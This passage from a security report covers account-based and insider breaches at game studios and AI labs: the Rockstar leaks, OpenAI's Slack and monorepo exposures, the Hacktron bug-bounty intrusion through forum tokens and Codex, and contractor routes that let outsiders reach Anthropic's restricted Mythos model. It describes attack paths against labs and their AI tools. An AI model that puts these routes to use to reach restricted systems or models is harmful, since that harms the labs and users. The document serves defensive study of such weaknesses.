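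The FBI saw no Lapsus$ activity after September 2022 and thought the arrests were the likely reason, but the Board could not rule out that remaining members had joined other groups or taken a new name. By that September, other groups were using similar methods. Nwgen Team had split off from Lapsus$ in the middle of 2022 and used ransomware, which Lapsus$ had not. 0ktapus went after corporate logins and source code.

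The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote in its *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) that attacks in September 2023 had reinforced its findings. Arrests alone would not end this kind of crime, because the weaknesses it exploits are hard to fix. A software maker can fix a flaw for every customer who installs the update, but when help desks reset logins for strangers, each company has to change its own procedures and make sure its staff follow them even on busy days.

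## What one workplace chat account could reach: Grand Theft Auto VI, 2022

In September 2022 Arion Kurtaj, a 17-year-old member of Lapsus$, stole footage of the unfinished *Grand Theft Auto VI* from Rockstar Games and posted it online. He also got into the company's Slack and threatened staff there. Rockstar had not yet shown the public any of the game, and its parent company, Take-Two, had first acknowledged that it existed in February of that year. The previous game in the series had made a billion dollars in its first three days on sale (Kwai, *Hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI clips pleads guilty to cybercrimes*).

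### From a hotel room

Kurtaj was on bail at the time, charged with hacking the British telecoms companies BT and EE. Rival hackers had threatened him, so he was staying under police protection at a Travelodge in Bicester, near Oxford. Police had taken his computer. According to Hindustan Times' *Arion Kurtaj, GTA 6 hacker, pleads guilty to cyberattacks on Rockstar Games*, which draws on BBC reporting, he plugged an Amazon Fire TV Stick, a video streaming device, into the hotel television and added a Bluetooth keyboard and mouse. He also had a phone.

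The hard part of the break-in was getting a company's systems to treat him as an employee, and the quality of his equipment hardly mattered for that. The Fire Stick that made the headlines works as a crude computer when connected to a television and a keyboard, and much company software needs only a web browser. He may also have used this setup to control a better machine elsewhere.

Rockstar was one of three companies he attacked from the hotel. Help Net Security's *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account of the other two attacks. He stole and deleted data at the ride-hailing company Uber and sent its employees a lewd image, and the attack cost Uber more than $2.8 million. He also compromised data belonging to thousands of customers of Revolut, a digital bank.

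HotHardware's *LAPSUS$ Teen Hackers Found Guilty Of Audaciously Leaking GTA 6 Footage* summarises the evidence at Kurtaj's 2023 trial. Before the leak, he posted in an internal Rockstar Slack chat that he was an attacker, that he had downloaded all the data for *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and that he would "start releasing the source code" unless the company contacted him on Telegram within 24 hours. Rockstar did not reply, and he then posted 90 clips, nearly an hour of footage in all, on a fan forum under the name TeaPotUberHacker.

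The clips appeared over the weekend of 17 and 18 September. Leaks on this scale were so rare that some people thought the videos were fake, until *Leak of ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hits the internet* (Schreier and D'Anastasio, 2022) reported that people familiar with the game's development had confirmed they were real. On the forum, Kurtaj hinted that he was also behind the attack on Uber, which turned out to be true, and wrote that he was "looking to negotiate a deal". By then he had less to bargain with, because he had already given away the footage and could only threaten to publish more.

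The clips showed that one of the playable characters was a woman. Engadget's *GTA 6 hacker pleads guilty to stealing and leaking gameplay footage* calls this a secret until the leak, but according to Schreier and D'Anastasio, Bloomberg had already reported it, along with the setting in a fictional Miami. So the clips probably did more damage by looking rough than by revealing secrets. They were the only public footage of the game for more than a year, until the first official trailer, and Rockstar had never meant to show them to anyone.

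It is less clear how much source code Kurtaj had. The 2023 indictment, as LBC quotes it, refers to "the stolen source code", which suggests that he had at least some. Hindustan Times and Engadget report that he published source code with the clips, while Help Net Security and Kwai mention only the threat. He probably released a sample. He claimed to have downloaded everything, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

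### What is known about the way in

A jury decided in 2023 that Kurtaj had carried out the hacks, and he admitted it in November 2026. Reports of the two cases don't cover how he first got into Rockstar, which the prosecution may not have needed to prove in detail.

Engadget calls the attack phishing, which means using a fake message or web page to trick somebody into giving up a credential, but it gives no details. Mint's *GTA 6 hacker Arion Kurtaj, who breached Rockstar with Amazon Fire Stick* (2026) reports that the prosecution said he used social engineering on Uber, Revolut and BT/EE, a list that doesn't include Rockstar. He may well have deceived somebody at Rockstar too, since Lapsus$ often used deception, but that is a guess based on his record, and the group also bought credentials and paid insiders.

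Another, more specific story is that the intruder deceived a Rockstar employee in India. It remains unconfirmed and does not appear in the reports of either court case, though naming a country makes it sound better sourced than it is.

It is also unclear where the clips were stored. They are often assumed to have come from Slack, and Gfinity Esports' *GTA 6 leaker committed huge hack with a Travelodge TV* states that Kurtaj breached Slack and took the 90 videos from it. But Gfinity Esports is a gaming site reporting second-hand, and Hindustan Times and Mint both describe the theft of the clips first and then say he "also" got into Slack, as if the two were separate.

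The length of the clips offers some support for the claim that they came from Slack. The 90 clips total just under an hour, or about 40 seconds each, which is roughly what a developer might record to show a colleague one bug or one new animation. People often post such clips in chat, but a bug-tracking system or a shared drive would contain similar ones, so Slack is the likely but not certain source. The court evidence does show that Kurtaj could post in Rockstar's chat, so he could presumably read some of it too.

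### Why chat is worth breaking into

A program like Slack divides a company's conversation into channels, each for a team, a project or a subject. Employees can usually search old messages in every channel open to them and download the files posted there. Companies often leave many channels open to all staff, because people work faster when they can look up an answer instead of asking.

This undermines restrictions a company has set elsewhere. Suppose a studio lets only a few hundred people download builds of its game. A tester sees a car fall through a bridge and posts a half-minute clip of it in a channel with two thousand members. The tester has done nothing wrong, but anyone whose account can open the channel can now see a piece of the game. After several years of development, the channels may hold enough pieces to give a fair picture of the whole game. An outsider can also watch a clip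 on any phone, whereas an unfinished build may need special hardware or a connection to the studio's servers.

The people who review access to the build server are unlikely to notice any of this, because their records still show access limited to a few hundred people. To apply least privilege properly, they would have to track copies as well as originals, and employees make new copies every day.

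Staff also use chat to post links to the code repository, the design documents and the list of known bugs. These links do not give an intruder access by themselves, but they show what other systems the company has and what they are called. Axel Gembe has said that at Valve he had to work out the network's layout from a badly configured name server. In a busy workplace chat, staff post this kind of information whenever someone new joins, and they sometimes post the credentials that groups like Lapsus$ looked for.

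Workplace chat also reveals who does what. When somebody asks in a channel why a build failed, the person responsible for builds replies. An intruder who reads for an afternoon could learn who approves access requests, who started last week and who is away until Monday. Little of this would count as confidential, but it is very useful to someone planning to deceive an employee, because the lie can include the right names and project.

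An account also lets the intruder pose as a colleague, because workplace chat messages usually appear under the account holder's name and photograph. Employees who have learned to be suspicious of outside email have much less reason to doubt a request from someone they know, especially if it comes in the middle of an existing conversation.

Kurtaj gave up this advantage by announcing himself, much as Lapsus$ had at Microsoft. Once he posted the threat, Rockstar knew someone was in its chat and could look for the account he was using.

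Chat messages could be more valuable at an AI lab than at a game studio. Forty seconds of footage show only a small part of a game, but a message explaining why a training run finally worked may contain the whole secret. A lab could reduce what a single account can reach by deleting messages after a few months or restricting access to more channels. But researchers who find the official channels too restrictive may move their discussions to private apps that the lab cannot monitor.

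### Kurtaj's case and Rockstar's bill

The 2023 trial at Southwark Crown Court lasted seven weeks. Psychiatrists had found Kurtaj unfit to stand trial because of severe autism, so the jury decided only whether he had carried out the hacks, not whether he was criminally responsible. On 21 December 2023 he received a restricted hospital order "for an unlimited period" (City of London Police, 2023). He would stay in a secure hospital for life unless doctors decided he was no longer a danger. According to Franzese, in *The hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI has been sentenced*, the court had heard that he wanted to go on committing cybercrimes, and he had reportedly been violent in custody.

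The hospital order lasted only about two years, although many accounts of the leak end with it. A doctor who assessed Kurtaj in late 2025 found him fit for trial. In January 2026 a court ruled that the order could be lifted, and he went to an ordinary prison to await trial on the original charges. On 16 November he pleaded guilty to four computer misuse offences, one of fraud and one of having a mobile phone in prison. A week later Judge Mark Turner sentenced him to nine years, less two for his time in hospital. Kurtaj had already served enough of the remaining seven to be released that day on licence, which means he is supervised and can be returned to prison if he breaks the conditions.

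Seven other charges will "lie on file" (Martin, 2026, *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hacker sentenced to seven years*), which means prosecutors cannot pursue them without a court's permission and they do not count as convictions. The 2023 indictment included three counts of blackmail, but none of the offences he admitted in 2026 was blackmail. He has not been convicted of blackmailing Rockstar, though prosecutors still say he meant to, and the Slack message is hard to read any other way.

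Legal trouble did little to stop him. He attacked Rockstar while on bail for earlier hacks, and prosecutors say that in March 2026 he used the phone in prison to send a mocking message to the emergency number 999. The other teenager in the 2023 trial, later identified as Thalha Jubair, was found guilty of hacking Nvidia and received a youth rehabilitation order. The Straits Times' *British hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI footage* reports that a court has since jailed Jubair for five and a half years over an attack on London's public transport operator.

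Rockstar told the court in 2023 that recovery had cost $5 million and taken "thousands of hours of staff time", according to GamesRadar+'s *The GTA 6 leak cost Rockstar $5 million* (2023). At the sentencing in 2026 the judge put the cost at $1.5 million, excluding wider commercial consequences. The Straits Times does not explain the difference. The judge may have counted fewer expenses than the company did, and a victim's own estimate tends to be high, as Valve's was.

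Both figures are tiny beside the game's earnings. The game came out on 19 November 2026 and made $3.79 billion in retail sales on its first day, so even $5 million is about 0.13% of that. Rockstar might have sold still more without the leak, but it is hard to find any sign of lost demand in those numbers. The staff felt the leak more directly. Schreier and D'Anastasio reported that employees were stunned and that many worried about how management would respond.

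### More Rockstar leaks in 2026

Rockstar tightened its security after 2022, partly by ending remote work, but more of its material leaked four years later. Around 18 August 2026, three months before the release, someone calling themselves CyberLeek began posting new clips of the game. Reports differ on whether CyberLeek is a person or a group. Ardetto (2026), in *The GTA 6 Leak Situation Explained*, describes a manifesto that came with the clips. Its demands were that publishers stop selling digital pre-orders, stop charging extra for content already in a game's files, and keep single-player games playable offline after the servers close.

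CyberLeek also promoted a cryptocurrency token that fans could buy to vote on what should leak next. Kurtaj had no chance of being paid unless Rockstar answered him. CyberLeek could make money from the audience, so the company could not stop the scheme by refusing to negotiate.

In one clip, someone had written "LEEK" on a wall in bullet holes, which persuaded many doubters, according to *The "Grand Theft Auto VI" leak is speeding ahead* (Scribner, 2026). Unless the clip was faked, whoever made it was playing the game, since old test recordings would not contain such a scene. Ardetto cites IGN's reporting that CyberLeek probably had, or had once had, a full playable build. A playable build is a much bigger loss than the 90 clips of 2022, because someone who has one can record as many new clips as they like.

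Take-Two got posts containing the footage removed, and on 20 August it applied for federal subpoenas for Microsoft and Discord records that might identify the leaker. CyberLeek posted more footage the same day. Scribner reported that Take-Two's market value fell by about $2 billion during the leaks and then recovered. The fall was hundreds of times what Rockstar said it had spent on recovery after the 2022 leak, though a drop that reverses within days is a poor measure of lasting harm.

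A separate archive of about 192 gigabytes appeared on 18 September. Veja's *Novo vazamento da Rockstar expõe dados confidenciais de GTA V e VI* reports that it contained the complete source code of *Grand Theft Auto V*, internal tools and plans for cancelled expansions. The *Grand Theft Auto VI* material included early 3D models and map data from 2014 and 2015. Most of this was of more interest to fans than to competitors, but it shows that a company's discarded work can still be worth stealing years later.

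The Brazilian magazine ties the archive to a breach in December 2023 and does not connect it to the 2022 theft. Kurtaj was in custody that December, so he is unlikely to have carried out a new break-in. But December 2023 could be when stolen files first surfaced rather than when someone copied them. A connection to the 2022 theft is therefore possible, but there is no evidence for one.

On 19 November, the day the game came out, CyberLeek claimed to have released a development build for the Xbox. The build lacked the main executable, which starts the game, so nobody could play it. VGC's *Cyberleek claims to release development build of GTA 6* (2026) reports that CyberLeek threatened to release that file when a timer ran out, or earlier if the token reached a certain market value.

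The build's label dated it to November 2026. If that is correct, the build cannot have come from the 2022 theft, and CyberLeek was still getting new material three months after the first clips, while Take-Two was using the courts to find out who was responsible. Engadget treats CyberLeek as a different leaker from Kurtaj, who was in prison when the clips began. How CyberLeek obtained the game remains unknown. What has come out so far would fit a stolen staff account, an employee with a grievance, or a leak at one of the outside firms that handle a game before its release.

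## What ordinary staff accounts can reach at AI labs

Lapsus$ obtained more than 250 projects through a single Microsoft account, and Arion Kurtaj got into Rockstar's Slack and threatened staff there. AI labs have at least as much reason to limit what each account can reach. It is hard to judge from outside whether they do, and most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. This may be because OpenAI restricts access less than its rivals do, or because more of its current and former employees talk to reporters. Outside OpenAI, a startup called Cathedral Systems said in late October 2026 that it had got into Slack channels at Anthropic.

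### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In 2023 an outsider read discussions among OpenAI's employees and took details about the design of the company's technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) relayed a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that the discussions took place in an online forum. OpenAI has since told Reuters that the hacker reached only Slack channels available to the whole company, so the "forum" was probably Slack. The stolen details concerned GPT-4, according to the Reuters story in The Indian Express. OpenAI released that model in March 2023.

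The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI presumably mentioned that the channels were company-wide to make the breach sound minor, and it was minor in the sense that nobody got past a special restriction. But if those channels held details about GPT-4 that were worth stealing, any employee's account could reach them, even a new employee's, so an intruder would not have needed to target anyone in particular. OpenAI has said that it "identified and fixed the underlying issue" but has not explained what it was, and it is not known whether the details amounted to a few remarks or a usable description of the model.

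Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the police or the FBI either, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government and so posed no threat to national security. The press reported the breach more than a year later.

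OpenAI's reason for not telling the public is common, since a company often has a legal duty to report the loss of other people's data but much less of a duty to report the loss of its own secrets. Other labs may therefore have lost research in the same way without anyone outside hearing of it. OpenAI's reason for not telling law enforcement is weaker. It relied on its own view of who the hacker was, which the FBI might have been better placed to check, and even a private hacker can sell or pass on what he takes. Valve and Rockstar never had the choice to keep quiet, because their stolen material was already on the internet.

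Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, in which case OpenAI's researchers would in effect be working for China too. After the break-in he shared the memo with some board members. He has since said that OpenAI fired him for raising such concerns with the board. OpenAI denies this and disputes his account of its security. No public evidence shows that a foreign government was behind the 2023 breach, so the memo is best read as a warning about what OpenAI's controls would have allowed.

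Other employees had made similar complaints before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that staff had warned leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information relatively easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. All five are anonymous and may have grievances. OpenAI says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security.

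### One repository for most of the code

Reuters reported that anyone with access to OpenAI's monorepo, the single repository for most of its code, could see the details of many of the company's projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work.

On GitHub, which hosts OpenAI's monorepo, read permission covers a whole repository (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). A company can require a colleague's approval before anyone changes a particular folder, but it cannot let an engineer read one folder while hiding another. It can therefore apply least privilege only to the repository as a whole, and because nearly every engineer needs some of the code, nearly all of them get access to everything in it. Companies accept this because a monorepo makes it easier to work across many projects at once.

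Accounts differ on how much a thief could learn from OpenAI's monorepo. People familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal that it holds the company's "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make its models faster and more efficient, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*. They did not think it held the model weights. OpenAI says the monorepo also lacks critical details of the models, and that much of the most sensitive work is elsewhere. Both accounts could be accurate, since a method that speeds up training can be valuable without revealing the design of a particular model. But OpenAI did not say that all of the most sensitive work is elsewhere, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is in the monorepo.

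Some employees also worried that a motivated intruder could still find crucial information in research notes on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources say the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, so this part of the account is less accurate today.

Employees could also alter some of the tools used with the models. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. Staff often adapted these tools to their own work, and the company did not always test the changes, so a researcher could have introduced a security flaw without noticing. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

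Independent security researchers have reported similar problems. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), they said they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI staff's internal communications, and other flaws that would have let them see internal code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. They said OpenAI disregarded them at first.

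### Hacktron's way in, July 2026

The best-documented example comes from three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup. They were looking for flaws in OpenAI's systems under a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. On 23 July 2026 they began with OpenAI's public community forum, which runs on software made by another company, Discourse.

The researchers used a flaw in the forum software, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, to take control of the server and collect the tokens of people who had logged in. A separate fault in OpenAI's login system let these tokens also work on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex to the company's GitHub, and the researchers reached the monorepo through that connection. The operation took less than 72 hours.

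No one had deceived the employees, who had only logged in to their own company's forum, and hardware keys would not have protected them against stolen tokens. The forum account itself was of little use, but it mattered because OpenAI's systems also accepted the product forum's proof of identity for access to code repositories.

The researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file to show how far they had got, then stopped. They say they did not read or download private source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes, which is roughly what proposing a change and then stopping would involve. The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack* describes the work as an authorised test, for which OpenAI paid 6,500 dollars. OpenAI confirmed its own fix about 14 hours after the first report. It also cancelled the affected tokens and narrowed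 what a forum login can do.

Hacktron wrote that what it could in theory have accessed "was huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails", since people can connect all of these to ChatGPT and Codex. The researchers did not test this, and the access would vary by employee. Such access is easy to overlook because it can build up gradually. An employee might connect a code repository to an assistant one month and a mailbox the next, each for a sensible reason. The assistant account then gives access to more than any single system the employee uses, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

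One of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, described the team as "just three guys with Claude and Codex subscriptions", but they find flaws for a living, and Mint reports that they had a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners. Still, the generally available version of Claude Opus 5, released while they were stuck, produced working attack code within hours. A small criminal group could probably get similar help, and would have gone further than the researchers, who stopped at a documentation file.

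### Employees with access of their own

An insider already has some access to a lab's systems. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been convicted.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on about 30 September staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. People in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and what the company's technology could do. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or take part in the meetings.

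The charge against Alfozan concerns a microphone, but the complaint also describes how he allegedly used his ordinary staff account. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that he asked a workplace productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which retells a Financial Times story, identifies the tool as Codex. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked it about OpenAI's dealings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. After ministry officials visited on 9 September, he allegedly asked for details of the meeting and any related internal context, such as Slack messages. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds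 that investigators reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

If this is right, OpenAI had kept him out of the meetings but left him free to ask the tool when and where they would happen and what colleagues wrote about them afterwards. It is unclear how much he learned from it.

Prosecutors now say he recorded dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations throughout September. The recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days, so most of those recordings would have to come from an earlier device or an earlier installation of the same one. Security staff later found a second, similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended.

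The prosecution has been less consistent about the value of the recordings. In the week before a bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 23 November, however, they told the court that many of the recordings involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. They also said they had found a photograph of a confidential partnership document on his phone. At the hearing, a prosecutor said he had trade-secret material on his computer. These statements are compatible, because someone can have a secret on a laptop without having stolen it for anybody,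 and investigators may still have been working through 540 recordings. The judge released him on bail, saying there was "no spy story" before the court for now. His lawyers call him an over-curious tinkerer. His trial should begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology. Google had hired him in 2019 to help develop software for its supercomputing data centres. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports, citing the 2024 indictment, that this job gave him access to the information and that he copied more than 500 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the data centres where Google trains and runs its large models.

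Reuters writes that he stole on behalf of China, while the US Department of Justice, when it charged him, accused him of working to enrich himself and two Chinese companies, one of which he had founded. Google noticed only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files about a year and a half after the first copies. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that he told an internal investigator he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

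Least privilege would have been less effective against Ding than against someone in Alfozan's alleged position. Alfozan allegedly sought information about meetings he had no part in, and a stricter system could have withheld that information from him. Ding needed at least some of the files for his job, because an engineer who builds software for a data centre has to know how it works, though Google could perhaps have given him fewer of them.

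### What got out

No report on these cases shows that anyone stole weights. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

| Case | Copy of the weights | Use of the running model | Knowledge of methods or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider at OpenAI, 2023 | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes: details about GPT-4 |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | No sign of it | Yes, through an employee's Codex; no report that it ran an unreleased model | Within reach, but Hacktron says it did not read the code |
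| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 (charge only) | No sign of it | Only the staff tool he was already entitled to use | Alleged: recordings of meetings and a photographed document |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 (convicted) | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes: more than 500 files on data centres |

The right-hand column has the most entries, which makes sense because a lab's knowledge is spread much more widely than its weights. But the pattern may partly reflect which cases get noticed and published. An outsider who only queries a model may leave less evidence than someone who takes files to another company.

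### When the intruder can ask questions

The size and disorder of a store of information used to offer some protection. They limited what Axel Gembe took from Valve's many development branches. OpenAI's monorepo was also dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

Ordinary search looks for matching words, so an intruder has to know what staff call a project to find files about it, then open the results one by one and understand enough to pick out those that matter. A language model with access to the same files can answer a question in plain words by trying several likely terms, opening what it finds, following references to other files and writing a summary, so the intruder needs much less time and expertise. For example, somebody who has never heard of a project could ask which change to the training code saved the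 most computing power last year.

An AI tool that can read staff messages can also combine information from them. One message may mention that a training run failed, another that a colleague changed a setting, and a third that the next run went well. Each is harmless enough to leave in an open channel, but together they can reveal a finding that the lab would have restricted if someone had written it up in one place. A manager who reviews access one document at a time would miss this.

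Even where these assistants show employees only what they could already open, as companies often say in their defence, that is limited reassurance, because people set many of those permissions years ago on the tacit assumption that hardly anyone would ever look. Erik Avakian, a former state security chief whom Plumb interviewed, advises companies to start with the credential an AI agent uses and work out everything it can reach in practice. He would give agents their own narrow identities instead of letting them inherit an employee's, and would split a monorepo where its parts need different levels of trust. These restrictions would make a lab's agents less useful, because agents work best when they can read widely.

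There is still little public evidence that anyone has used AI search to steal from a lab. Hacktron stopped before it searched the code. Alfozan is the only person accused of using a staff AI tool to find things he shouldn't have, and he allegedly asked about meetings, not training methods. The worry is based mainly on what these tools do every day for legitimate users, which seems a good enough reason to take it seriously.

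AI search can also help defenders. A question typed in full reveals more about a person's aims than a list of opened files does, and prosecutors have quoted Alfozan's questions against him. OpenAI said it used its own AI product to work out who had planted the recorder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). But staff discovered the device during a routine check, Antena 3 reports, so the questions had apparently not raised an alarm beforehand. Most of them would have looked innocent anyway, since many employees need to know things like how many people fit in a meeting room.

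An intruder could avoid leaving a record of their questions by copying the files and running a separate AI agent over them elsewhere. The lab would then have to notice the copying, which may be harder than noticing the theft of model weights because a store of text and code is far smaller.

### How many people can query an unreleased model

No lab appears to have published how many employees can send requests to its unreleased models. The public information about Anthropic's internal use of Mythos, and about the "broad" deployment that a lab described to the Future of Life Institute, is consistent with access for a few hundred people or for almost the whole company. It is also not public whether new employees get access automatically, whether contractors do, how many people can use versions without safeguards, or how many requests an account can send before someone questions it.

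The number of accounts with access matters because each one gives an intruder another chance. Suppose that each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 5 per cent with 50 accounts and about 63 per cent with 1,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and accounts are not really independent, since Hacktron got tokens for several employees from one server. A lab that knew its own figures could do the same calculation.

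Hacktron's route also suggests that an intruder might be able to reach an unreleased model through an ordinary staff account. The researchers were inside ChatGPT accounts that belonged to OpenAI employees. If staff pick internal models from a menu in those accounts, anyone holding the token could have picked one too. It is not known whether the menus offered any. OpenAI's assurances to Reuters covered where it keeps its code and weights, but not who can query its unreleased models.

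## Access through contractors and suppliers

Some people with accounts on a company's internal systems work for other firms. These firms answer customers' questions, test unfinished products, recruit specialists and supply the software for sales and personnel records. They need logins and data for that work, so their staff get some of the access an employee has. But they do their own hiring, buy their own laptops and monitor their own networks, and the client may know little about how well they do this.

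The attackers whom the Cyber Safety Review Board studied broke into business process outsourcers, firms that take over routine work such as customer support, to get at those firms' clients. The outsourcer already had trusted access to the client's systems, and its defences were sometimes weaker. Some of the organisations the Board spoke to had never considered that an attacker could get in through their outsourcers. Many outsourced workers also went through different onboarding and risk checks from the client's own staff. The Board thought cost was part of the problem, because companies outsource sensitive work to save money and may not weigh the saving against the added risk.

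A client also depends on the outsourcer to tell it when something has gone wrong. The Board cited a 2022 survey in which only 34 per cent of respondents believed their suppliers would report a breach to them, and more than half had in the previous year suffered a breach that began at a supplier. The first figure measures respondents' trust rather than suppliers' behaviour. Most clients' contracts also did not make clear who was responsible for preventing an attack or responding to one. After the attacks, some clients left the outsourcer, and those that stayed found it hard to check whether its security had improved.

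### Okta and its support contractor

Okta sells login systems to other companies, so an intruder at Okta could also threaten its customers. In January 2022 somebody broke into the network of Sitel, which supplied Okta with customer support staff. According to Okta's March timeline (Okta, 2022), its security team received an alert on 20 January that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the login prompt, so that person could not get into the account, and Okta suspended it 70 minutes after the alert.

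However, the intruder had another way in, by remotely controlling an engineer's computer that already had an open Okta session. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop. Requiring a second proof of identity doesn't help at that point, because the real engineer has already given it. Sitel owned and managed the computer, so Okta relied on Sitel to find out what had happened on it.

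Okta waited two months for the full report on the intrusion at Sitel. It passed its evidence to Sitel on 21 January. Sitel hired a forensic firm, whose report was dated 10 March, and on 17 March sent Okta a summary that did not include the intruder's screenshots. Lapsus$ posted those screenshots on 22 March, and Okta received the full report nine hours later. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), Okta admitted that it "should have more actively and forcefully compelled information from Sitel".

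Poor visibility into Sitel's systems also made the breach look bigger than it was. Okta at first warned all 366 customers (about 2.5 per cent of the total) whose accounts any Sitel employee had opened during the five days the intruder was in Sitel's network. In April Okta (2022) reported that the intruder had controlled one computer for 25 minutes and looked at two customers' accounts. Okta had paid for this second inquiry and had an interest in reporting a small number, but it gave every customer it had warned the forensic report and logs they could check.

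Least privilege limited the damage here. Sitel's engineers could start a password reset for a customer's user but could not choose the new password. They could not create users, download customer databases or open Okta's source code. The intruder saw some information in Slack and in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, but changed nothing. Okta then dropped Sitel and cut back what support engineers could see. It also decided to manage every outside device that connected to its support tools, so contractors would get more of the protections that applied to insiders.

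### The breach at Mercor

AI labs use outside firms such as Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers. In early 2026 a group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting applications to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that the code was meant to collect credentials and was removed within hours of its discovery. But programmers typically download the tool millions of times a day, so the code could do a lot of damage even in a few hours.

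Lapsus$ later claimed to have targeted Mercor and obtained its data. The original group had apparently gone quiet by the time of the Board's 2023 review, so these may be different people using its name. Fortune could not establish how they got the data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states that they got in through the LiteLLM compromise. This is plausible, but the article gives no evidence. It reports that the allegedly stolen data amounts to about 4 terabytes and includes personal information about people Mercor had recruited. Mercor now faces several class actions, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company.

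According to Bloomberg's source, the stolen material showed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of its models. This small detail was apparently the part that mattered most to Anthropic.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Participants were supposed to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

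A handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* describes bots that search GitHub for traces of such models.

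One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the forum post *Tymoteusz's Shortform*. The person had got this access through contract work for a company that evaluates those models, which Bloomberg did not name. The group then "made an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic had used for other models.

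A stranger cannot normally use a model just by knowing its location. Presumably the group used the contractor's access to get past the login and the guess to find the model. If so, the login worked for a model that nobody had assigned to the contractor, and only the endpoint's obscurity protected it. This is an inference, because Anthropic has not explained what happened. Enthusiasts also had some warning that Mythos was coming. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, notes that Fortune had already revealed its existence after a security lapse exposed details in a publicly accessible database.

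Some retellings conflate separate parts of the incident. Tom's Hardware says the contractor shared the model with "colleagues", but the others were members of the forum, and nothing suggests they worked for the same firm. It also says Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". According to Bloomberg, the Mercor data only helped with the guess, and the group still needed the contractor's access.

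### What Bloomberg saw and what Anthropic confirmed

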